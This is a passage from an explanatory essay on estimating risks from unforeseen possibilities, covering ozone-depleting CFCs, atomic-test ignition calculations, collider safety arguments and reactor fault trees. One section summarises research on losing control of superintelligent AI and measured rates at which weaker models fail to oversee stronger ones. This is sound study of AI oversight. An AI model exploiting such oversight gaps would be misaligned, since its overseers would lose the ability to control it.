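The catch-all is also hard to revise, because updating a hypothesis by Bayes' rule requires knowing how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The balloon samples of 1975 could support Molina and Rowland's hypothesis because it predicted how much CCl₃F there would be at each height, but they could not count for or against "something else", which predicts nothing specific about them.

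### Adding a possibility to the list

When somebody does think of a new possibility, Bayes' rule does not say how to make room for it, because it had no earlier probability. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, under which the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. If the new possibility gets probability q, each old possibility A goes from P₀(A) to

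P₁(A) = (1 − q) · P₀(A).

For any two old possibilities A and B, the ratio P₁(A)/P₁(B) is therefore the same as P₀(A)/P₀(B). The following invented figures show a chemist adding ozone loss to a list of outcomes, with q = 20%:

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No serious harm | 90% | 72% |
| Poisoning | 6% | 4.8% |
| Fire | 4% | 3.2% |
| Ozone loss | Not on the list | 20% |

"No serious harm" is 15 times as probable as poisoning before and after the chemist adds ozone loss. The rule does not supply the 20%, and the result depends on how the chemist described the old outcomes. If the chemist had written "neither poisoning nor fire" on the first line, that outcome would already have included ozone loss. Its 90% would split into 70% and 20%, and the other two figures would not change.

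*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) extends the rule to cases in which a person learns a fact as well as a new possibility. A patient gives diseases A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The doctor says that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that tests have ruled out C2. If the patient divides C's probability equally, each variant gets 1/8. Removing C2 leaves a total of 7/8, and dividing by that total gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. A is still twice as probable as B. But if unforeseen evidence rules out part of every old possibility, the rule allows almost any change in the probabilities, except that impossible outcomes stay impossible.

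The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can be a good reason to change the old ratios. In one example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after saying they had to work late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Somebody then suggests they are planning a surprise party for you. An affair now seems less probable relative to ordinary friendship, although you had considered both possibilities from the start.

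Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the visit you thought friendship nine times as probable as an affair, and that such a visit is 50% probable given an affair and 1% probable given friendship. Seeing the visit lowers the probability of friendship to about 15%. Now suppose friends have a 10% chance of planning a party, and that planning one makes the visit 50% probable. The probability of the visit given friendship rises to 5.9%, and the probability of friendship to about 51%.

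A defender of the rule can reply that only the meaning of the evidence changed, not the original odds of nine to one. That saves the rule in this example, but the person has to re-examine old evidence whenever a new possibility comes up. The stability of CFCs, for instance, seemed to be a point in their favour before 1974 but afterwards became part of the case against them.

### Estimating what has not been seen

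Statisticians can sometimes estimate the probability of meeting something new. Alan Turing devised one method during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If N observations include n₁ kinds seen exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is

n₁/N.

Suppose an inspector has 1,000 reports of accidents with the old refrigerants: 600 poisonings, 350 fires, 47 cases of corrosion and three accidents that were each the only one of their kind. If the inspector removes one report at random and treats it as the next to arrive, it will look new only if it was the only one of its kind, which is true of three reports in 1,000. The estimated chance that the next report will describe a new kind of accident is therefore 0.3%.

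Schipper analyses a related formula in which, after T observations of k different kinds, the probability of a new kind is

(αk + θ)/(T + θ).

The numbers α and θ represent how strongly a person expects novelty. For the inspector's 1,000 reports and six kinds, the probability that the next report is of a new kind is about 0.1% with α = 0 and θ = 1, and about 0.4% with α = 0.5 and θ = 1.

Both methods require repeated observations under similar conditions. The inspector's 0.3% applies to the next accident with an old refrigerant, not to the release of a new gas. For an untried plan, N and n₁ are both zero, so the Good–Turing estimate is 0/0. The other formula gives a probability of 1 when T is zero, but only because the first observation is always new. Ozone loss would not have appeared in the inspector's files anyway, because it does not happen at any particular refrigerator.

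The inspector could instead study the histories of chemicals introduced earlier. But a fair sample would have to include chemicals that caused no trouble, and collections of case studies usually concentrate on the ones that did. Even a good estimate of the chance of a new kind of harm wouldn't show how large the harm would be.

### The dangers of not acting

Doing nothing can also have unlisted consequences, so a rule against any plan that might have an unlisted danger would forbid inaction too. In 1930, rejecting CFCs would have meant keeping refrigerants known to poison people to avoid a harm nobody could name. The European Environment Agency accepts that CFCs were less hazardous in conventional terms than the gases they replaced, and says that acknowledging ignorance does not mean opposing all innovation.

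The objection is a good reason to reject a blanket ban, but it does not show that the unlisted dangers of ammonia and CFCs are equal. People had used ammonia for years, and it dissolves in rain, so harm from a leak is likely to be local and brief. Any harm from CFCs would be worldwide and continue long after production stopped. CCl₂F₂ stays in the air for an average of 102 years, so half of any amount released is still there after about 71 years. A planner could weigh this difference without knowing what the harm would be.

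The agency therefore suggests screening new chemicals for persistence, which should make future surprises smaller. The solvent methylchloroform, which later revisions of the protocol also restricted, lasts only about five years in the air. Its concentration peaked in 1992 and then fell significantly, while the concentration of CCl₂F₂ was still rising in 1995. However, such a screen would reject some harmless persistent chemicals and miss short-lived ones that do their damage quickly.

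The costs are hard to compare because, as the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* points out, those of preventing harm are usually tangible and immediate, while those of failing to prevent it are less tangible and come later. But governments could restrict some uses of CFCs and allow others. Midgley developed Freon for refrigerators, which release it only when they leak or are scrapped. During the Second World War, people began using it to spray insect repellent, which releases all of the gas. Kettering calls this use unforeseen. In the late 1970s the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway restricted CFCs in spray cans but not in refrigerators. A government could have done the same before anyone knew about the damage to ozone, on the grounds that a persistent gas should stay inside the machine.

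## Ruling out a named disaster in atomic tests and particle colliders

The physicists who designed the first atomic bomb could name the catastrophe they had to rule out, whereas nobody had thought of ozone when Midgley tested Freon. In 1942 Edward Teller asked colleagues at Berkeley whether the heat of an atomic explosion might set off fusion in the air, in which light atomic nuclei join and release energy. If each reaction between nitrogen nuclei triggered others, the fusion could spread through the whole atmosphere. Physicists later had to answer similar fears about particle colliders. In both cases they had a specific disaster to exclude and well-tested laws of physics to work with, which few people judging a new plan will have.

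### Energy gained and energy lost

Fusion in air needs extremely high temperatures, because nuclei repel each other electrically and only fast ones get close enough to react. But hot air also cools, because the nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give it off as radiation that escapes through the transparent air. Burning can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than radiation cools it. A physicist can check whether this could happen by comparing the two rates at every temperature, without tracing the explosion step by step.

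Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller made this comparison in a Los Alamos report called LA-602, dated August 1946. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists chose pessimistic assumptions. They supposed that any two nuclei that touched would react, that each reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), and that all of this energy would stay in the air nearby. They then calculated a "safety factor":

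safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

If the factor is above 1, the air cools and the burning dies out. Its lowest value was about 1.6, at a temperature just above 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees).

No bomb of the time could have heated enough air to that temperature. The hot region would need a radius of more than 50 metres to contain the reaction products, and heating it would take over a thousand tonnes of bomb material, even at perfect efficiency. In so large a region, electrons would also lose energy by colliding with escaping light (Compton scattering). According to the report's abstract, reprinted in part in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, this "will make a chain reaction in air impossible".

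Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were less confident at the end of the report. They acknowledged that the burning might spread in a more complicated way than they had modelled, and that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe. They called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore laboratory, concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. Even if the oceans held twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do, igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

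### What the physicists knew before the test

The first atomic test took place on 16 July 1945, thirteen months before the date of LA-602, which is often described as the calculation that cleared it. The evidence for earlier work on the problem is mostly recollection. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described that work in a 1991 interview, published in full in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (2015). He said that he had looked at the problem in 1942 and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Teller later gave the problem to Konopinski at Los Alamos, and Bethe considered the matter settled before the test. Konopinski and Teller also seem to have written an unpublished report in 1943. The wartime reasoning probably resembled LA-602, but the 1946 text cannot show how closely.

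The best-known number has even weaker support. Robert Oppenheimer took Teller's worry to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. Nautilus dates their meeting to July 1943, but Bethe's account puts it in 1942. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the threshold as one in three million.

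Bethe said Buck had misunderstood Compton, and that ignition was impossible, not just improbable. He later told the physicist Adrian Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, thinks Compton probably did give Buck the figure, since Compton never corrected the article. Nautilus is more doubtful, because many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Either way, Kent finds nothing in LA-602 that could yield a probability. A safety factor of 1.6 means that the burning dies out if the assumptions are right, but it doesn't measure how likely they are to be right.

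### An overlooked reaction

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific under the name Castle Bravo. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers' calculation included energy from lithium-6 but omitted the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the explosion's energy. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, classify this as a failure of the model, not the theory. The designers were experts who understood nuclear physics and knew the stakes were high, but their description of this bomb left out an important reaction.

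When Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not know how fast a reaction would go, they assumed a very high rate, which protected them against one kind of mistake that the Bravo designers later made. But they could do this only for reactions they had thought of, including some between nitrogen and the hydrogen in steam. An overlooked reaction that raised the energy gain by a factor of two and a half, as in the Bravo test, would have eliminated a margin of 1.6. The comparison is loose, since the Bravo forecast was a best estimate, whereas the 1.6 came from pessimistic assumptions at a temperature that no bomb could produce. Still, a calculation of this kind depends on a complete list of the important reactions.

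### Collisions that nature has already made

A collider accelerates particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven in New York State, was built to collide gold nuclei, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, mainly collides protons. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), Brookhaven's director asked four physicists in 1999 to report on three ways RHIC might destroy the Earth.

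*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, covers a black hole that swallows the planet, a change in the vacuum, and a strangelet. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough collision might start a bubble of lower-energy vacuum, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing many "strange" quarks, which do not occur in ordinary nuclei. If strangelets exist, are stable and have a negative charge, one might convert the nuclei around it into more strange matter until nothing else was left.

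Physicists can argue against each danger from theory, but they also have evidence that does not depend on knowing the danger. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking planets and stars for billions of years, some of them with far more energy than any collider can supply. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, worked out how often this happens. A cosmic-ray proton needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match an LHC collision when it hits a particle at rest. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ such rays strike each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, and its age is about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so the total so far is

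5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5 × 10¹⁸ × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 3.5 × 10²² collisions.

Ellis and colleagues expected about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of the LHC's two largest detectors over their planned lifetime. Cosmic rays hitting the Earth have already produced the equivalent of more than 100,000 LHC programmes. The Sun's surface area is 10,000 times larger than the Earth's, so cosmic rays have produced the equivalent of about a billion programmes there, and about 10³¹ across the visible universe.

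The rule of three turns these numbers into bounds on the chance that one LHC programme causes a disaster:

| What has survived | LHC programmes so far | 95% upper bound for one more |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth | 10⁵ | 3 in 100,000 |
| The Sun | 10⁹ | 3 in a billion |
| The visible universe | 10³¹ | 3 × 10⁻³¹ |

The Earth's survival alone is weak evidence of safety when this many lives are at stake. With 6.5 billion people alive, a 3 in 100,000 chance of disaster amounts to about 195,000 expected deaths. The bottom row gives far stronger evidence, but only for a disaster that we would know about wherever it began. We would know about a bubble of new vacuum because it would have spread and destroyed us, but astronomers might easily miss the loss of a single star.

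This calculation isn't specific to black holes, strangelets or vacuum bubbles. It applies equally to a particle no one has imagined, provided that cosmic rays would also have made it and it would have behaved the same way. Ellis and colleagues therefore say that their method could be extended to other exotic phenomena. The equivalent for the town council would be discovering that an identical microbe had been living in millions of lakes since before there were fish. That evidence would limit P(U), the chance of catastrophe by an unlisted route, without anyone having to list the routes.

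### Products that move too slowly

The argument has a gap, however. When a cosmic ray hits a particle at rest, whatever they produce keeps moving fast in the direction of the ray. At a collider, two beams meet head-on and their momenta largely cancel, so a new particle may be almost stationary. A dangerous particle made at a collider might therefore stay in the Earth, even if the same particle would pass through it when made by a cosmic ray.

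Strangelets raise a version of this problem. Jaffe and colleagues used the Moon as their detector because it has no atmosphere to shield its surface. They estimated that about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei had taken place there without converting the Moon into strange matter. But a fast strangelet might break apart in lunar rock before doing any harm. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, which can produce slow strangelets. These would drift into newly forming stars and make them explode, so the observed number of exploding stars limits how many such strangelets there can be. That argument fails if strangelets decay before they reach a star but live long enough to do damage on Earth. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found further ways both bounds could fail.

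Jaffe and colleagues replied that no limit is possible "if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". They relied mainly on theory, under which each condition for a disaster is unlikely. Later experiments supported some of their assumptions. RHIC collided copper nuclei, which are close in size to the iron nuclei on the Moon, as well as gold, and the same model described the products of both. Ellis and colleagues compare finding a strangelet among the products of such hot collisions to making an ice cube in a furnace.

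In the first version of their report, the reviewers said that their weaker bounds on the risk of a strangelet disaster left "a comfortable margin of error". The weakest was about one in 10,000. After Kent criticised this, they lowered the bound to about one in 100,000, withdrew the reassurance and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent calculates that the revised bound still allows 60,000 expected deaths, and that the figure from Dar and colleagues, 2 in 100 million, allows 120. These are upper limits and the true risk may well be zero, but Kent argues that nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

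For comparison, British rules for nuclear waste aimed to keep the yearly chance of serious harm to a small group below one in a million. Kent scales this limit from about five people to the world's population, which gives about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. The calculation places no value on future generations. It also leaves out the benefits of research, which could justify accepting some risk.

### Black holes and dead stars

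The slow-product problem is most serious for black holes. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* notes that the RHIC reviewer Frank Wilczek had assumed accelerators could not produce them, and that advances in string theory later undermined his reasons. If space has extra dimensions, gravity might be strong enough at very short distances for the LHC to make microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to vanish almost at once by emitting particles, a process called Hawking radiation, but nobody has observed this directly.

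In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) therefore considered the case where the theory was wrong and the black holes were stable. If the black holes had an electric charge, matter would slow them down in a well-understood way that does not depend on what they are. Cosmic rays would then have left many of them inside the Earth and the Sun, which have survived. A neutral black hole would interact only through gravity and could pass through either one, so their survival is little evidence about whether neutral black holes are dangerous.

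A white dwarf is the remains of a star, with about the mass of the Sun packed into the volume of the Earth. It is dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. Giddings and Mangano calculated how quickly a trapped black hole would grow, assuming the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in a white dwarf. The answer depends mostly on the distance at which gravity returns to its ordinary strength:

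| Distance at which gravity becomes ordinary | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Below about 20 nanometres | A black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Sun has left |
| Above about 1.5 nanometres | Black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can see |

The two ranges overlap, so every possible distance falls into at least one. In the first range the black holes are harmless on any timescale that matters, and in the second they cannot exist in a stable form. Neutron stars, which are denser still, provide a further check. Their magnetic fields reduce the energy of many incoming cosmic rays, so Giddings and Mangano considered black holes made in a companion star that then fly into the neutron star. This check depends on the mix of protons and heavier nuclei in cosmic rays, which was still uncertain. They also worked out a bound from high-energy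 neutrinos but did not treat it as certain, because nobody had yet measured how many of these neutrinos there are.

This is a strong answer for stable black holes, but it is less general than the original argument. The argument from the survival of the Earth and the Sun applies to any charged product, known or unknown. The white dwarf calculation applies to a neutral product only once someone has worked out how that product slows down and grows. An unknown slow, neutral particle would need its own calculation, which nobody can do until the particle has been described.

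### Survivors as witnesses

Any argument from the Earth's survival has another gap. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that observers always find that their own planet has survived, however rare survival is. If cosmic catastrophes destroyed almost every planet, the few remaining observers would still look back on billions of years without one. They published this criticism five years after RHIC began running.

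The survival of other planets and stars is better evidence of safety than Earth's, since we could be here whether or not they had survived. A planet that had turned into a black hole would still pull on the others with its gravity, and astronomers have found no such invisible planet. Many stars have survived for more than 10 billion years. But a bubble of new vacuum would travel at the speed of light, so we could never see it destroy something else before it reached us.

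For that case, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date at which the Earth formed, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Suppose that catastrophes sterilise any given region of space once every τ years on average. The chance that a region lasts for a time t is then e^(−t/τ). If f(t) is the rate at which habitable planets form at time t, observers should find themselves on planets with formation dates distributed as

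f*(t) ∝ f(t) · e^(−t/τ).

If τ were one billion years, a region would be about 60 times as likely to survive for 5 billion years as for 9.1 billion, and nearly all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. The Earth's late formation therefore suggests that catastrophes are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years. Using the Brookhaven review's claim that natural collisions are at least a thousand times more likely than accelerators to cause a disaster, they put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year.

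Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objected that the factor e^(−t/τ) is justified only if catastrophes can ruin a region before its planets form. A black hole passing through empty space moves on, so it does not endanger planets that form there later. If catastrophes destroy only planets that already exist, we can learn nothing from the Earth's formation date about how common they are. The extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper thanks Kent for spotting loopholes. It applies the dating argument to vacuum decay, which would ruin a region in advance, and relies on planets and old stars for the other dangers.

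Kent's second objection is harder to answer. Under the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review, the factor of a thousand shrinks to ten. Those assumptions may be unlikely, but a bound of 10⁻¹² holds only if their probability is far below 10⁻¹², and nobody had shown that it was.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the LHC below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even someone who made only one mistake in every billion billion arguments would be far too unreliable to support that number. Ord and colleagues showed how to account for such mistakes.

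Let X be the event that the catastrophe happens, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Either the argument is sound or it is not, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) is the chance of catastrophe given a sound argument, written P(X|A), times the chance that the argument is sound. The same holds for "not A", which gives

P(X) = P(X|A) · P(A) + P(X|not A) · P(not A).

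A safety report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose it puts the risk at one in a billion, and suppose that one argument in a thousand of this quality has a serious flaw. Suppose also that if this one is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The risk is now about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so lowering the report's figure, even from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁴⁰, would hardly change the total.

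Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often arguments fail. One statistical study of biomedical papers implied that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all examined them as closely as the best journals do. The strangelet argument based on exploding stars has about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Mistakes can enter through the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age failed because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, and NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because two pieces of software used different units.

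For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the second term of the formula, the probability that the safety argument is flawed and the disaster happens, must then be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A), the probability of disaster given a flawed argument, must be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to assume a figure that low and concluded that the existing safety report should not be the final assessment of the LHC's safety.

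### Objections to the formula

The formula follows from the rules of probability, so critics have to dispute how people use it. One complaint is that doubt about an argument might mean the risk is lower than estimated, not higher. That can happen with a moderate estimate, but when an estimate is close to zero, almost every other value is above it.

Under the formula, a second argument can still strengthen a safety case if it does not share the first one's weaknesses, because the two are less likely to fail together. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for providing one, since their white dwarf calculation holds even if Hawking radiation does not exist. But such arguments are seldom fully independent. Kent points out that bounds from astronomy also rely on theory, so one mistake about the physics could weaken both arguments.

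Ord and colleagues also address the objection that the formula would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for the pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end in disaster. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take reports at face value, the example's one-in-a-billion probability still rises to about one in 10 million.

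The most serious difficulty is P(X|not A), because the result depends heavily on it and there is little evidence for any value. With the report's figure fixed at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand, the total varies as follows:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
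| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

A flawed safety argument can still have a true conclusion, and finding the flaw does not by itself make the danger more likely. Tegmark and Bostrom found a real gap in the Brookhaven review, but after they repaired it the risk still looked very small. Jaffe and colleagues similarly point out that the assumptions that invalidate the cosmic-ray bounds do not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely.

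This is a good reason to reject one in ten for the LHC, though it does not establish one in a billion. To choose a value, a physicist has to judge how plausible the danger would be without the safety argument, which again means judging what physicists might have overlooked. The formula therefore works better as a check on extreme claims than as a way of calculating risk. It shows, for example, that Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ cannot be a reasonable degree of belief.

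### A "Compton constant" for AI

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, the physicist who had worked on the dating argument, called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of superintelligent AI, before they build it. His own estimate was above 90%. The name comes from the story of the three-in-a-million calculation, which may never have been done.

The estimate followed *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), in which Tegmark and three students at MIT measured how well weaker AI models can supervise stronger ones in four games. They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent would be expected to score about 91%. At that gap, supervision succeeded about 52% of the time in a debating game and less than 14% of the time in the other three. Drawing conclusions from these measurements about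 the loss of control of the Earth requires assumptions about how large the gap will be, whether the games resemble the real task and what happens when supervision fails.

In LA-602, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could reduce their question to a comparison of two rates of energy flow, but no comparable quantities are known for AI that would show a system cannot escape control. The collider reviews also relied on evidence from cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions for billions of years with results astronomers can observe. There is no such natural record for superintelligent AI. A developer's argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability comes closer to a bound, but it depends on tests of that model.

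*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the lack of such evidence does not justify ignoring the risk. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and risk managers often have to work with imprecise, disputed probabilities based on expert judgement. The paper also considers the objection known as Pascal's mugging, that anybody could block any plan by claiming a tiny chance of an enormous enough disaster. It replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

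For the same reason, the formula of Ord and colleagues affects the AI debate differently. The possibility of a flaw in the argument raises the total when the estimate is close to zero and lowers it when the estimate is close to one. Suppose Tegmark's argument for 90% has an even chance of being unsound, and the risk would be 10% if it were. The total is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%. Doubting the argument nearly halves the estimate, but the result is still about 17 million times 3 in 100 million, a limit a hundred times stricter than Compton's reported threshold.

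## Listing the paths to a reactor accident

A nuclear power plant has thousands of pumps, valves, cables and gauges, and operators who sometimes make mistakes, so nobody can establish that it is safe by comparing two rates of energy flow, as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did for the atmosphere. In the 1970s, engineers therefore tried to list every important sequence of failures that could end in disaster and to estimate how often each would happen.

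Earlier estimates had little basis. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, researchers calculated in 1957 that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. The US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. In the 1960s a contractor produced estimates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission remarked in a 2016 history that, at the lowest of these, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The Atomic Energy Commission attributed the large error to the difficulty of allowing for failures that share a cause.

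### Event trees and fault trees

About 60 people led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, produced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400. They focused on melting of the reactor core, because only melting fuel can release a large amount of radioactivity. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after the nuclear reaction stops, so the core will melt if every cooling system then fails.

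Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a problem, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to the broken parts, operator errors and maintenance errors that could cause it. Engineers can use a fault tree to estimate how often a system will fail, even if it never has, if they have data on its parts.

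In an invented example, a small leak occurs once in every 100 reactor-years. Emergency pumps must refill the reactor, and some hours later another system must take over the cooling. The emergency system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and one valve that has to open. Each pump fails one time in 100 and the valve one time in 10,000. The emergency system fails if both pumps fail or the valve stays shut, so its chance of failure is about

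(1/100 × 1/100) + 1/10,000 = 2/10,000.

If long-term cooling fails one time in 10,000, the event tree has three paths:

| After a small leak | Result | Frequency per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency and long-term cooling both work | No melt | Nearly 10,000 |
| Emergency cooling works, long-term cooling fails | Melt | 1 |
| Emergency cooling fails | Melt | 2 |

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, the overall risk is the sum of the frequencies of the paths that end in core damage. In this case, the total is three meltdowns per million reactor-years.

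This calculation assumes that the pumps fail independently. Suppose instead that one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a crew that services both pumps incorrectly. The chance of losing both rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000. Suppose also that the engineer has left out a branch: after one leak in 500, the operators misread a gauge and switch off pumps that are working. The total changes as follows:

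| Tree | Melts per million reactor-years |
|---|---|
| Original | 3 |
| With the shared cause | 13 |
| With the omitted branch | 23 |
| With both | 33 |

If the engineer had allowed for a factor-of-five error either way, the original range would have been 0.6 to 15, and the corrected figure would lie well outside it. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake. Each system in the tree either works or fails, so the probabilities of all the paths add up to 1 even if the engineer has left something out.

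Shared causes are a serious problem in real plants. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety.

### One melt in 20,000 reactor-years

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. For the 100 reactors they expected by 1980, that meant one chance in 200 each year. They thought the most likely kind of melt would kill nobody, because the plant would contain most of the radioactivity. To estimate the worst cases, they calculated the effects of 140,000 combinations of release, weather and exposed population. They put the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people soon afterwards at one in 100 million per reactor-year. They said their probabilities might be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction.

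The team acknowledged that there was "no way of proving" that they had considered every important accident sequence. They thought it unlikely that they had missed one, partly because they knew where a plant's radioactivity was and what could make fuel melt. They could work backwards from a melted core instead of forwards from everything that might go wrong. The town council with its microbe has no such starting point, because the routes to an ecological catastrophe do not all pass through one known physical event. Even so, an engineer can know that fuel melts when cooling stops without knowing everything that might stop the cooling.

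After complaints in Congress that the study's results seemed more certain than they were, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed seven reviewers. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the method sound but its stated margins of error "greatly understated". The reviewers could not say whether the estimate of one in 20,000 was too high or too low. The study had dealt poorly with shared causes of failure, and they doubted its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. But it may also have overstated the risk, because it made many cautious assumptions and its trees left out improvisation by operators, such as the emergency repairs at Browns Ferry.

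Such trees can never be complete in a mathematical sense, so Lewis and colleagues proposed a practical test in which engineers show that the missing sequences add little to the risk. An omission would matter if it at least doubled the risk. Nobody had found one that large since 1975, though some of the reviewers had "a nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up.

By then reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years without a meltdown, but the study's estimate was up to 100 times lower than that record alone could support. The physicist Frank von Hippel, a reviewer, doubted that anyone could use the trees to justify so large a difference with high confidence. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

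### Three Mile Island

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped in the secondary cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps did not work because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. A relief valve opened to let out excess pressure and then stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped, the operators shut down pumps that the reactor needed, and part of the core melted. People outside the plant received no significant dose of radiation.

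The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history compares the accident with the study:

| Element of the accident | Did the study cover it? |
|---|---|
| A small leak leading to core damage | Yes, and it ranked small leaks above large ones |
| Containment of severe core damage | Yes |
| The reactor's design | No, it analysed a pressurised-water reactor from another manufacturer |
| Operators turning off needed pumps after misreading a meter | No |

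Whether this counts as a success depends on what the list is for. The category "small leak, then loss of cooling" may be enough for estimating the total risk, but an operator needs the actual sequence, including the misleading panel, to recognise it in time. The plant's own safety analysis helped less than Rasmussen's. It did not address leaks from very small breaks, according to the American Nuclear Society, and a stuck relief valve made the plant behave quite differently than it would in the leaks the analysis did address.

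The regulator had made too little use of the list it had, so a better one would not have been enough. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the regulator's research and rules did not reflect the study's findings on small leaks and human error. Operator mistakes are also harder to put into a tree than broken pumps. The regulator's advisory committee on reactor safety, the ACRS, found that the way analysts treat human error can change the results greatly.

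### Fukushima and the count of melted cores

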